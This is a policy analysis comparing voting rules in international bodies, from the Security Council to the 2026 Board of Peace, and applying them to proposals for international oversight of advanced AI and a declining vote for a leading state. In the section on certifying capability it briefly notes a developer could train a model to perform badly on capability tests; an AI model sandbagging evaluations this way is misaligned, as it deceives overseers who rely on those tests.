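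China and Japan left much of the hardest bargaining over their regional fund to the IMF. A borrower can draw only 40% of its limit unless it has an IMF programme or expects one very soon. This spares the two rivals having to agree on tough conditions for a neighbour. Nobody used the regional fund in its first fifteen years, so its voting rule has never been tested on a contested loan.

### The Board of Peace

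In November 2025 the Security Council endorsed the Board of Peace to oversee the reconstruction of Gaza, with a mandate until the end of 2027. Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution but abstained. In January 2026 the United States invited about 60 governments to join the board. The charter sent with the invitations did not mention Gaza and described an organisation for conflicts anywhere (Magid 2026, *Full text*, *The Times of Israel*).

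Each member has one vote, and a majority of those voting decides, "subject to the approval of the Chairman". The charter names Donald Trump as chairman. He also:

- decides which states to invite, and can remove any of them unless two-thirds of members object
- approves the agenda and settles disputes about what the charter means
- must confirm every amendment
- chooses his own successor.

A state's membership lasts at most three years unless the chairman renews it or the state pays more than $1 billion in cash in the first year. Only resignation or incapacity can end the chairman's term, and a finding of incapacity requires a unanimous vote of an executive board that he appoints. The organisation dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless he renews it by 21 November. Because he controls renewal under this sunset clause, the other members cannot end his veto by waiting for it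 to expire.

The veto also belongs to the chairman personally, not to a state. The United States has one vote, like every other member, and a future American president who was not chairman would have only that vote. Members have some protection because they can leave immediately and can refuse to take part in any mission.

Twenty states, including the United States, signed the Board of Peace's charter on 22 January. By September the Board's website listed 28 members, including Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Indonesia, Pakistan, Israel and Vietnam. The list may be unreliable. It included Belarus, whose delegation had not received visas for the signing, and still showed Orbán as Hungary's prime minister months after his defeat. According to TRT World (2026), the United States was the only permanent member of the Security Council to have joined by late February.

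China's foreign ministry confirmed that China had been invited to join the Board of Peace and, without explicitly refusing, said the country would defend an international system with the UN "at its core" (Ahram Online, *China says will defend UN system after 'Board of Peace' invite*, 2026). Russia said it was still working out its position when it skipped the first meeting (IANS, *Russia to skip first meeting of Board of Peace*, 2026). Two weeks later, a Russian official asked how the Board would coexist with the Security Council (The Jakarta Post, *Russia questions how Trump's Board of Peace will work*, 2026). Putin had offered $1 billion from Russian assets frozen in the United States, which Kohut, Maślanka and colleagues interpret as an attempt to loosen sanctions (*Trump's Board of Peace*, 2026).

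American allies gave more varied reasons. A French official told Axios that the charter went beyond Gaza and raised questions about respect for the UN (*Macron declines to join Trump's Gaza peace board*, 2026). Britain did not want to sit on a board to which Putin had been invited. Only Italy objected directly to inequality. Its constitution allows it to limit its sovereignty only "on equal terms with other states". Al-Monitor's *Italy won't take part in Trump's Board of Peace, Corriere says* (2026) described the charter as incompatible with that condition. But Italy belongs to the IMF and the UN, where other states have more votes or a veto, so its objection makes more sense as one to control by a single foreign leader. The New Arab's *Italy FM rules out joining Trump's 'Board of Peace'* (2026) explained it that way. Kohut and colleagues suggest that governments anxious to stay on good terms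 with Washington preferred to cite obstacles of this kind.

Russia and China let the UN Security Council give the Board of Peace a mandate that would expire in 2027, and either of them could veto an extension. Joining the Board would have put them under a chairman with a veto they could not equal. They have kept working with Washington where they have equal rights. In November 2026 the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and promised, as permanent members of the Security Council, to reform the UN, according to China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

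### Does the power to block explain the choices?

The table includes Poland, which opposed a voting rule without being a rival in the usual sense, and developing countries as a group.

| Design | Leader | Rival or objector | Could it block alone? | Response | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security Council, 1945 | United States | Soviet Union | Yes | Joined | Great powers should not have to act on decisions they opposed |
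| IMF, 1945 | United States | Soviet Union | Rarely | Stayed out | Needed more study; privately, joining without a loan would look weak |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | Soviet Union | No | Refused | Could not trust the majority |
| IAEA, 1957 | United States | Soviet Union | Not on the board | Joined | Agency should respect sovereignty and answer to the UN |
| Intelsat, 1964 | United States | Soviet Union | No | Founded Intersputnik | Telephone traffic should not give one state a majority |
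| IMF, since 1980 | United States | China | No | Joined, wants more votes | Shares should reflect economic weight |
| Seabed Authority, 1982 | Developing countries' majority | United States | On mining rules | Refused | Votes did not protect its interests |
| Seabed Authority, 1994 | Same | United States | On mining rules and money | Signed, never ratified | Senators cite sovereignty and payments |
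| Global Environment Facility, 1994 | Western donors | Developing countries | Yes, as a group | Joined | Wanted balanced representation |
| EU Council, 2007 | Germany and other large states | Poland | No | Accepted after a delay | Wanted votes based on the square root of population |
| Chiang Mai fund, 2010 | China and Japan | Each other | Only on fundamental matters | Joined | Wanted a regional supplement to the IMF |
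| New Development Bank, 2014 | China | India | No | Joined | Equal shares prevent domination |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, 2015 | China | India | No | Joined | Wanted finance for infrastructure |
| Same | China | United States | No | Stayed out | Doubts about governance and standards |
| Board of Peace, 2026 | United States | China and Russia | No | Have not joined | The UN should keep the central role |

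The power to block action against themselves does not reliably predict whether rivals will accept an unequal institution. It does in the cases of the Security Council and the Baruch Plan, but China joined the IMF and India joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with fewer votes than the leader and no veto. The United States stayed out of the seabed regime even after others offered it strong blocking rights.

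An institution's power over a member it outvotes explains more of the cases in the table. The IMF can criticise China's exchange rate but has little power over a country that does not borrow from it. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank could refuse India a loan, and the IAEA could not inspect Soviet weapons plants. By contrast, the atomic authority Baruch proposed would have run mines and factories on Soviet territory. Rivals seem willing to be outvoted when losing would do them little harm, and to insist on a veto when losing could threaten their security.

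Low stakes alone are not enough to persuade rivals to join, however. Intelsat could hardly have harmed the Soviet Union, and a member of the Board of Peace can leave at any time. In both cases one side visibly controlled the organisation, rivals would have lent it prestige by joining, and they already had alternatives in their own satellites or their UN vetoes. India had less reason to stay out of a bank that would lend to it.

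The table's fifteen cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and five of them involve the same two states between 1945 and 1964. Soviet relations with Washington may explain those choices better than any voting rule. The reasons governments gave are also weak evidence, since the Soviet government explained Bretton Woods differently to different audiences. The table also omits many designs that rivals would have refused, because leading states rarely propose terms they expect a rival to reject unless they are content to go ahead without it.

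## Voting rules proposed for international oversight of advanced AI

An international body for advanced AI might limit the training of new models, inspect data centres, decide which models developers may release, and punish states that break the rules. No organisation has these powers yet, but researchers have drafted voting rules for several proposed organisations that would. China has also founded an international AI organisation with a much milder purpose, and its first members signed its voting rule in July 2026.

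### What the members would vote on

Limits on training usually cap the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A deadlock among members stops large training runs if each one needs their approval, but lets them continue if runs are legal until members forbid them. Caps also need to be lowered regularly, because developers keep learning to train better models with the same number of operations. If lowering a cap requires unanimity, a single member can let it weaken every year by blocking the change.

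Inspections have to happen quickly, and a suspect should not be able to stop them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can therefore demand a "challenge inspection" of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote, so a suspect would need 31 other governments to vote against the inspection. No member has ever demanded one, so nobody knows whether a great power would let the inspectors in.

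Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, once they are on the internet. Mistakenly refusing a release only delays it, so there is a good case for letting a fairly small minority block one. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers can still cut customers off, so a simple majority might be enough to approve such sales.

Penalties raise the problem that Baruch faced over atomic weapons. A powerful state will block penalties against itself if the rules allow it, and may refuse to join if they don't.

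### Forethought's plan for a joint project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a single project, modelled on Intelsat, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which matter to the supply of advanced chips.

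Votes would follow equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that stop training their own frontier models, would share 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

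Companies and individuals would get no votes for their equity, so the United States, with 52 points, would hold at least two-thirds of the votes by itself if 78 or fewer points carried votes. If all the equity carried votes, it would need another 14.7 points to reach two-thirds, and the other founders' 15 would be just enough.

| Which equity carries votes | V | US voting share | Points the US needs from others |
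| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except 22 points that companies hold | 78 | 66.7% | None |
| All except the 10 points for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All except those 10 points and 12 that companies hold | 78 | 66.7% | None |

Forethought's draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits that members receive and non-members in good standing do not. This suggests that most of the 10% would carry no vote. If so, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points for the United States to hold two-thirds of the vote alone.

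The United States might even start with more than two-thirds of the votes. Unsold equity presumably has no vote, so before the first sale V would be at most 77 and the American share at least 67.5%. That share would fall below two-thirds only after other countries had bought more than one point of equity, or more than 11 points if the 10% carries no vote.

The founders' count would then be the only formal check on the United States, though a fairly strong one. Even with its four English-speaking allies, the United States would have only five founders and would need a sixth from the chip suppliers. The four suppliers could block any major decision by voting together, however little equity they held.

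However, the draft treaty in the appendix omits the count and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Treaty amendments, the release of weights, the choice of developer and enforcement are all major decisions, so under this text the United States might be able to make them all alone. The omission looks like an oversight, and Forethought describes the note as work in progress, but it removes most of the protection the plan offers.

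The list of major decisions also omits whether the project should let a member train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP and whether to change that limit, so the United States could settle both by simple majority. It could apparently also decide alone whether to pause training, unless a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes already required a pause. That matters because Forethought counts the chance to slow down at dangerous moments among the plan's main advantages.

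The draft also does not specify who decides whether a question is major. If that were an ordinary decision, the United States could classify a question as ordinary and then win the vote on it. The great powers' old "double veto" in the Security Council also depended on controlling how a question was classified, though it was used to block decisions rather than pass them.

Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get board seats. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2% and no seat, though it would presumably still count as one of the nine founders.

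China could join as a non-founder, but it would get very little protection. If it bought all 23 percentage points for sale, it would have 23% of the votes, or 25.6% if the 10% carried no votes. It would need more than 33.3% to block a decision that requires a two-thirds majority. The United States and the other founders could therefore outvote it on matters that affect China's security, which is the kind of arrangement the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

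Forethought admits that the group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust", but argues that a small group may be the only feasible way to get any international control over AGI, and that the likely alternative is American control with no foreign votes. It also admits that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. In response, it suggests encouraging China to join later and keeping Taiwan out of the founding group, which might make it easier for China to join.

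Another objection is that the United States could seize the data centres once the project had succeeded. Half of them would be on American soil, and voting rules could not prevent a military seizure, so the plan relies on physical safeguards. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would require six of the nine founders to act together. The United States would count as one of the nine for this purpose, whatever its equity. The shutdown switches are less clearly defined. If any founder could use one alone, New Zealand could stop the project with 0.2% of the equity.

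The United States might accept these terms because it would share the cost, secure its supply of chips and keep control of most decisions. Forethought suggests that the other founders form a coalition before negotiating, since together they could threaten to withhold chips and the machines that make them. It concedes that such threats look unlikely now, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close.

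### Two members, two vetoes

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for an agreement to prevent such a project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and argue that nobody, including an international body, knows how to make an AI much smarter than humans safe.

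The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a thousandth of Forethought's limit and about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification, and either country could veto its decisions. The general ban would continue without further votes even if the two countries disagreed, so deadlock would be less dangerous than in an organisation that has to approve each restriction or renew it regularly.

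A fixed ban becomes less strict as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need half as many operations to get the same performance. After three years, a run at the limit would produce a model that once needed eight times as many operations. The technical body would want to lower the limit, but either state could block the change. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into better methods partly for this reason, but secret research is harder to find than a large data centre.

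Disagreement between the United States and China would also prevent a formal finding against either of them, and each could protect a third country, as the United States and Russia have done in the Security Council. The agreement supports independent checking by both governments, so neither would have to rely on the Council to find out what the other was doing. Neither state's veto would stop the other from responding alone. If the United States concluded that China was cheating, it could publish its evidence, restrict exports or impose sanctions. The plan also provides for disrupting dangerous projects "if needed". This might work against a small country, but an attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

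About 190 countries would have to obey rules they couldn't vote on. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that decision-making should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities" and that the agreement can be changed faster if few parties have to approve. They expect the Council to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. If it kept deciding by consensus, each new member would have a veto. If each member independently approved 80% of proposals, 64% would pass with two members and 33% with five.

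The agreement's proponents accept that it would give up America's lead, postpone useful AI, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They argue that racing towards superintelligence is riskier, and that authoritarian abuse is more likely on the present course than under the agreement. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign, and offer a staged version that builds up to the full agreement.

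### Approvers or "k of n" for the rules in chips

Other researchers have looked for rules that do not depend on governments being willing to obey. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues published work on *hardware-enabled guarantees*, in which a secure device built into an AI chip checks each job against the rules and blocks jobs that break them. The rules would have to change over time, so somebody must hold the cryptographic keys that authorise updates.

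The work compares two ways of approving an update. With named approvers, every state on a list has to sign, which gives each one a legal veto. With "k of n", any k of the n key holders can approve the update over the objections of the rest.

The next table compares them for five key holders, assuming that each holder independently approves nine updates out of ten and that a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any given key.

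| Signatures needed | Chance that an update passes | Holders needed to block it | Chance that a thief gets enough keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five named approvers | 59% | 1 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Any four of five | 92% | 2 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Any three of five | 99% | 3 | 1 in 860 |

Named approvers protect better against theft, but a lost key or a government that refuses to sign blocks every update, including security fixes. A state could withhold its signature on an urgent fix until it got something it wanted.

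Major states would still have strong reasons to insist on a veto. In most international organisations an outvoted state can ignore the result, which makes losing tolerable, but a chip would carry out the new rule automatically. An update might slow a country's data centres, reveal what they were working on, or lift a limit on its rival. The choice of key holders would also worry major states. If any five of seven key holders could change the rules, and five were American allies, China would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in the early Security Council. China could respond by making its own chips without the device.

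Under a mixed rule, only the largest powers would keep their vetoes. Suppose the United States, China and five other states hold keys, and an update needs approval from the United States, China and any three of the others. If each holder approves nine times out of ten, about 80% of updates pass, compared with 48% if all seven have to sign. The United States and China could most easily build their own system, but their vetoes would still give them a reason to use this one.

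### Buying votes in a company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that one or more ordinary private companies, rather than a new intergovernmental body, develop AGI under the laws of their host country. Investors anywhere, including foreign governments, could buy shares.

Votes would then depend on money and could change hands daily, and no treaty conference would have to approve a larger Chinese or Indian stake. But selling shares worldwide does not by itself share control. A shareholder with 49% of the votes can lose every board election if the other 51% vote together, and some technology companies give their founders extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls more than half of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of the shares.

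Critics can object that poor countries could afford few shares and that the host government could override all the shareholders by regulating or seizing the company. Bostrom defends the model largely by comparing it with the alternatives. Governments could set it up sooner than a new treaty organisation because company and property law already exist, and it would give foreign investors more of a stake than a purely national project would. The comparison is persuasive on sharing profits, but the model would do much less to restrain the host, which would not need to win a shareholders' vote on a question of national security.

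### China's new organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only body discussed here that governments have founded. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the signing took place on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily. Xinhua reported that three days later China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and said that China was the first to ratify.

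SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 of them: sixteen that it classes as Asian, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Iran; thirteen from Africa; five from Latin America and the Caribbean; and Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The United States, India, Japan and the EU's members are not on the list.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sets out a voting rule for a Council of all members. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present and tries to decide by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

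The quorum is 26 of the 38 members, and if only 26 voted, 18 votes would carry a decision. The African, Latin American and Caribbean members alone could provide those 18 votes. If all 38 members voted, China could block a decision only if twelve others voted with it. China has given itself no formal privilege here, though it took more than a quarter of the votes at the AIIB.

The stakes probably explain much of the difference. WAICO's agreement covers only civilian AI, and its listed tasks include training officials, sharing technology and aligning standards, but not limiting training or inspecting data centres. A state that dislikes a decision can leave on a year's notice.

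China also has influence as the host and because it has far more AI expertise than most members. The organisation can accept money from governments, companies and individuals with the Council's approval, so China and its companies could pay for much of the work without extra votes. SESEC, which tracks Chinese standards on behalf of European bodies, leaves open whether the members will share control or adopt Chinese standards.

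Magliveras is more concerned about the organisation's early period, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, the quorum would be two. If only two attended and one abstained, a single vote could decide a matter.

The United States has responded by trying to discourage countries from joining China's framework. According to *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. In the draft, the department warned that countries joining China's framework would probably lose their place in the American-led coalition, and wrote, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." China's foreign ministry replied that every country has the right to choose its partners.

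The warning would matter most to states that want both Chinese cooperation and American technology. Kazakhstan, for example, had joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains (*US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race*, 2026). WAICO had already grown from 29 signatories to 38 by mid-August (*China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). The foreign ministry's figure in November was also 38, but it counted founding members, so the lack of change is weak evidence that the American pressure worked.

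### Who can act, block and escape judgment

For the chips, the last column shows who could stop a new rule aimed at it, since the device would enforce existing rules without a vote.

| Design | Who can start action | Who can stop it | Who can shield itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought, summary | The US on ordinary matters; two-thirds of votes and six founders on major ones | The US, any four founders, or others with over a third of votes | The US |
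| Forethought, draft treaty | The US on ordinary matters, and perhaps on major ones | The US; others only if they have over a third of votes | The US |
| Scher and colleagues | The US and China together | Either | Either |
| Chips, named approvers | All approvers together | Any approver | Any approver |
| Chips, k of n | Any k holders | Any n − k + 1 holders | No single holder, if k is less than n |
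| Bostrom's company | Its board, which shareholders elect | A majority of shareholders, or the host government | The host government |
| WAICO | Two-thirds of members voting, if consensus fails | Over a third of members voting | No single member, but it has no stated power to judge violations |

Among the treaty proposals, the two that would police AI development let the strongest state or states block a finding against themselves. WAICO gives no member that protection, but it can impose little on its members. Only chips with a k-of-n rule could impose a decision on a major power against its interests, which is why a major power seems least likely to install them.

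Designers could narrow the protection that vetoes give by letting the United States and China block sanctions but not inspection findings. Inspectors might publish, without any vote, how many chips they counted and how much computing each site had used. An accused state with a veto could still escape punishment, but it could not stop other governments from seeing the evidence and responding individually. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, this would mean exempting inspection reports from the two states' veto over the technical body. Both governments would worry about revealing secrets, so the reports might have to be limited to a few agreed measurements.

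## Designing a declining vote for a leading AI state

Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project would give the United States 52% of the votes and leave any reduction to later negotiations. A treaty could instead set the reduction at the start. The illustrative schedule below begins at 52% and ends just below the share needed to block a decision that requires 85% of the votes.

| Leader's voting share | Can it pass ordinary decisions alone? | Can it block alone at two-thirds? | At 75%? | At 85%? |
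| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | No | No | No | Yes |
| 14% | No | No | No | No |

Ordinary decisions need more than half the votes. The leader's share of the vote falls in uneven steps because each step takes away one power. After a cut from 40% to 35%, the leader could still block everything it could block before, so the cut would be a concession only in appearance.

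Members can choose when the leader loses its veto on a subject by setting the voting threshold for that subject. They might require two-thirds for the budget, 75% for the choice of developer and 85% for treaty amendments. The leader would then keep its veto over amendments until the last step, so the other members could not amend the treaty to speed up the schedule. The leader could not easily stop the schedule either, because even with 52% of the vote it would need another 33 points to amend the treaty.

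The outcome also depends on who receives the 38 points that the leader gives up. Suppose twenty other members share 48% of the votes at first, and the largest has 12%. If the freed votes are divided in proportion to members' existing votes, the largest ends with 21.5%, well above the leader, and from the third row onwards it can block decisions that require 85% of the votes on its own. If the freed votes are divided equally, as Intelsat's surplus votes were, the largest ends with 13.9% and never gets a veto.

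Forethought ties votes to equity, but limiting only the leader's votes would let it give up control and still keep 52% of the profits throughout.

### What sets off each step

The next table lists four possible triggers for reducing the leader's share of the vote, assuming a treaty that takes effect at the start of 2028. When the trigger is new members joining, their votes come entirely out of the leader's share.

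| Leader's share falls to | Date | Votes that new members hold | Leader's share of the world's AI computing power | Capability milestone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 2031 | 12% | Below 60% | AI completes month-long research projects unaided |
| 30% | 2034 | 22% | Below 50% | AI does most of the project's own research |
| 20% | 2037 | 32% | Below 40% | AGI |
| 14% | 2040 | 38% | Below 30% | Five years after AGI |

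If the leader's share of the vote falls on fixed dates, nobody has to certify that a condition has been met. The treaty should name calendar years, because if the dates counted from its entry into force, the leader could gain time by putting off ratification while work went ahead on provisional terms. The bigger weakness is that fixed dates don't adjust to how fast the technology advances. If AGI arrived in 2029, the leader would still have its majority for at least another year.

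Whoever keeps the treaty's official records could certify how many votes the newcomers hold. The trigger should count votes, not members, because the AIIB nearly doubled its membership without reducing China's share. The leader could still admit close allies, which would lower its own share but leave its side in control. It could also keep newcomers out. Forethought's draft makes that harder by treating the exclusion of a willing applicant as a major decision, which takes two-thirds of the votes. But the plan is to sell equity in stages, and the timing of a sale appears to be an ordinary decision, so a leader with a majority could put off the next sale.

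### Measuring computing power

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States. Different measures give similar figures for the American share but not for China's.

| What the measure counts | China's share |
| --- | --- |
| Number of AI chips | About 18% |
| Performance of computing clusters on its territory, May 2025 | 15% |
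| Performance acquired since 2022, including chips made in China | About 10% |
| Performance that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% |

If a treaty gave China more votes once it reached 12%, two of these measures would support China's claim and two would not. The highest figure is high because China relies more on weaker chips. The lowest, from Epoch AI's data on chip owners, leaves out smuggled chips.

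Smuggling is hard to correct for. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Adding chips that Chinese companies use remotely brings the figure to almost half (Grunewald 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Customs data do not resolve the uncertainty. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). China could lower the leader's measured share by declaring its smuggled chips, but it would then have to admit where it got them.

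The treaty would also have to define what makes a chip American or Chinese. Five American companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power, some of it abroad, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers do not own the chips they use. Ownership and location also differ in the supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, linked Swiss companies to nine positions in the chain but found only one on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies had one position, while Vietnam's territory had four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of link by itself gives a government control.

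An independent statistical office could certify the figures, probably from Taiwanese customs records, since companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. China might refuse to let its votes depend on those records.

Even a perfect measure would have a serious flaw, because the leader's vote would not fall if its share kept rising. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States' share of newly acquired computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. On that trend, the leader would never reach the first step. It would keep its majority as it grew stronger, which is when the other members would most want protection.

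### Certifying a capability

OpenAI and Microsoft had a trigger of this kind for nearly seven years. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces how the test for AGI changed.

| Period | How the companies would know that AGI had arrived |
| --- | --- |
| From 2019 | OpenAI's charter defined it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work |
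| 2023 agreement, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies the declaration |
| April 2026 | No test, only fixed dates |

OpenAI and Microsoft limited the effect of their AGI milestone before they dropped it. OpenAI said their October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to its models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI. Since April 2026, the companies' obligations to each other have not depended on whether OpenAI has reached AGI (Quartz, 2026). Rival governments would probably also prefer dates to a panel's verdict on AGI, since these two business partners did.

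One difficulty is defining the threshold for AI capability. Forethought's 2026 draft includes both physical and cognitive tasks, while its earlier report on Intelsat, Forethought (2025), included only cognitive ones. An AI that could do any office job but could not repair a boiler would meet the earlier definition but probably not the later one, so the choice of definition could result in years of extra votes.

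The certifiers would also be under pressure, because when they say yes, the leader loses votes and everyone else gains. Forethought leaves the decision to an expert committee without specifying who appoints it. If appointing the committee is an ordinary decision, the United States could choose the members alone. A developer could keep its best model out of the tests, or train it to do badly on them.

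An outside body might be more credible in ruling on whether a treaty's milestone has been reached. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a council of 40 states, a committee of 15 to 20 experts and a working group on AI capabilities. The UN created a scientific panel in August 2025 to write assessments, but not to make such rulings.

Members could reduce the leader's advantage by reversing the burden of proof, as snapback did for sanctions on Iran. If members with a quarter of the votes claimed that AI had reached a milestone, the leader's vote would shrink after 90 days unless two-thirds of the panel found otherwise. The other members could abuse this by claiming milestones too early, so the panel would need access to the project's internal test results.

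It is probably best to set a date for every step, with a milestone that can only bring that step forward. A leader that corrupted the panel would gain no more than the time left until the next date. Computing power seems unsuitable as a trigger because it is too easy to dispute and too likely to reward a growing lead.

### Forethought's deadline and the missing default

Forethought's draft also combines a milestone and a date. Its terms are interim, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If the committee dated AGI to 2030, the deadline would be 2035. A leader that blocked that finding could push the deadline back ten years, to 2045.

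Five years may also be far too long. In *Idea*, another Forethought proposal, MacAskill (2026) expects that AI could speed up technological progress so much that governments face a huge number of new problems within months or a few years. He suggests an earlier threshold, before any country has far more power than the rest. A panel of experts would decide when it had been reached, using technical benchmarks as guidelines. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month while governments negotiated. A month is very little time to write several treaties, but the other states would still have bargaining power.

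The draft treaty also has no default if the members miss the deadline. Amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, so a leader with 52% could block every proposal, and the interim terms would presumably continue, as Intelsat's did. The table compares that outcome with other defaults.

| If members reach no agreement | Who gains from deadlock | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The interim terms continue | The leader | The privilege becomes permanent |
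| The leader's share falls to the next step | The other members | They stall to gain votes, or the leader leaves |
| The organisation dissolves | Whoever holds the machines | An unrestricted race |
| All the project's AI shuts down | Any member that can bear the loss longest | One member extorts concessions from the rest |
| New development stops but approved services continue | Members that want to go slower, and rivals outside | Outsiders catch up |

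*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips whose built-in rules expire after, for example, three months. The chips then lock unless the states that hold the keys approve new rules. A majority could extend the old rules to stop a single state from extracting concessions by threatening to block new ones. But a state could cheat by agreeing to stricter rules, then secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centres.

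For this schedule, the second and last defaults work best together. The leader's share would fall to the next step, new training would stop for a fixed period, and services that members had already approved would continue. Members could postpone the step for up to six months with 75% of the votes, counting the leader at its lower share. If that share were 40%, the leader would need another 35 points from other members, so members with just over 25% could block the postponement.

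### If the lead widens

The United States accepted a declining vote at Intelsat partly because it expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought warns that the country may be less willing to accept one over AGI if its dominance is growing. Its lead in hardware does seem to be growing. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

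Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of when a state would prefer an agreement to a race. The agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth more, say 1.5, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. The expected value of racing is therefore:

**1.5 × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning**

| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing if the risk of catastrophe is 10% | Risk above which the leader prefers the agreement |
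| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.81 | Any |
| 80% | 1.08 | 17% |
| 95% | 1.28 | 30% |

A declining vote makes this worse, because the agreement loses value for the leader at every step. If the later steps cut its value from 1 to 0.8, even a leader with a 60% chance of winning would narrowly prefer to race at a 10% risk. The model is crude. For example, it understates the appeal of racing because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than nuclear war. But it shows that a leader could sign in good faith and want to leave ten years later.

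Leverage from outside the voting rule could help hold the leading state to the schedule. The United States, for example, depends on Taiwan to manufacture advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Suppliers could make deliveries conditional on each scheduled cut in the leader's vote. They would have to act together and accept lost sales if the leader refused. No such pact exists. The leverage would also fade once the leader had enough chips or could make its own, so the other members would have to use it early.

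### Decisions before the expiry date

A leading state may not need its votes later if it has already used them to make permanent decisions. At Intelsat, the United States chose the type of satellite while it had a majority. An AI project could release a model's weights, choose the principles that guide its models' behaviour or sign over commercial rights to a company. Lowering the leader's vote afterwards would not undo any of these decisions.

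The treaty could require an 85% vote for irreversible decisions from the start. A leader with 52% of the votes would then need another 33 percentage points from other members, and a group with just over 15% could block a decision. A temporary pause in training needs a low threshold instead, because failing to stop in time can also be irreversible. Members with a third of the votes could be allowed to impose a pause of a month or two. Both rules assume that members can recognise an irreversible decision beforehand. To keep the leader from labelling such a decision as ordinary, any members who together hold a quarter of the votes could add it to the list of decisions that require 85%.

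An end date also gives the leader a reason to hurry, as the European governments had when snapback was about to expire. In its last months with a majority, the leader could sign ten-year contracts and fill every senior post. Lowering its share by a point every few months would not help much, because its powers change only when the share crosses 50%, 33.3%, 25% or 15%.

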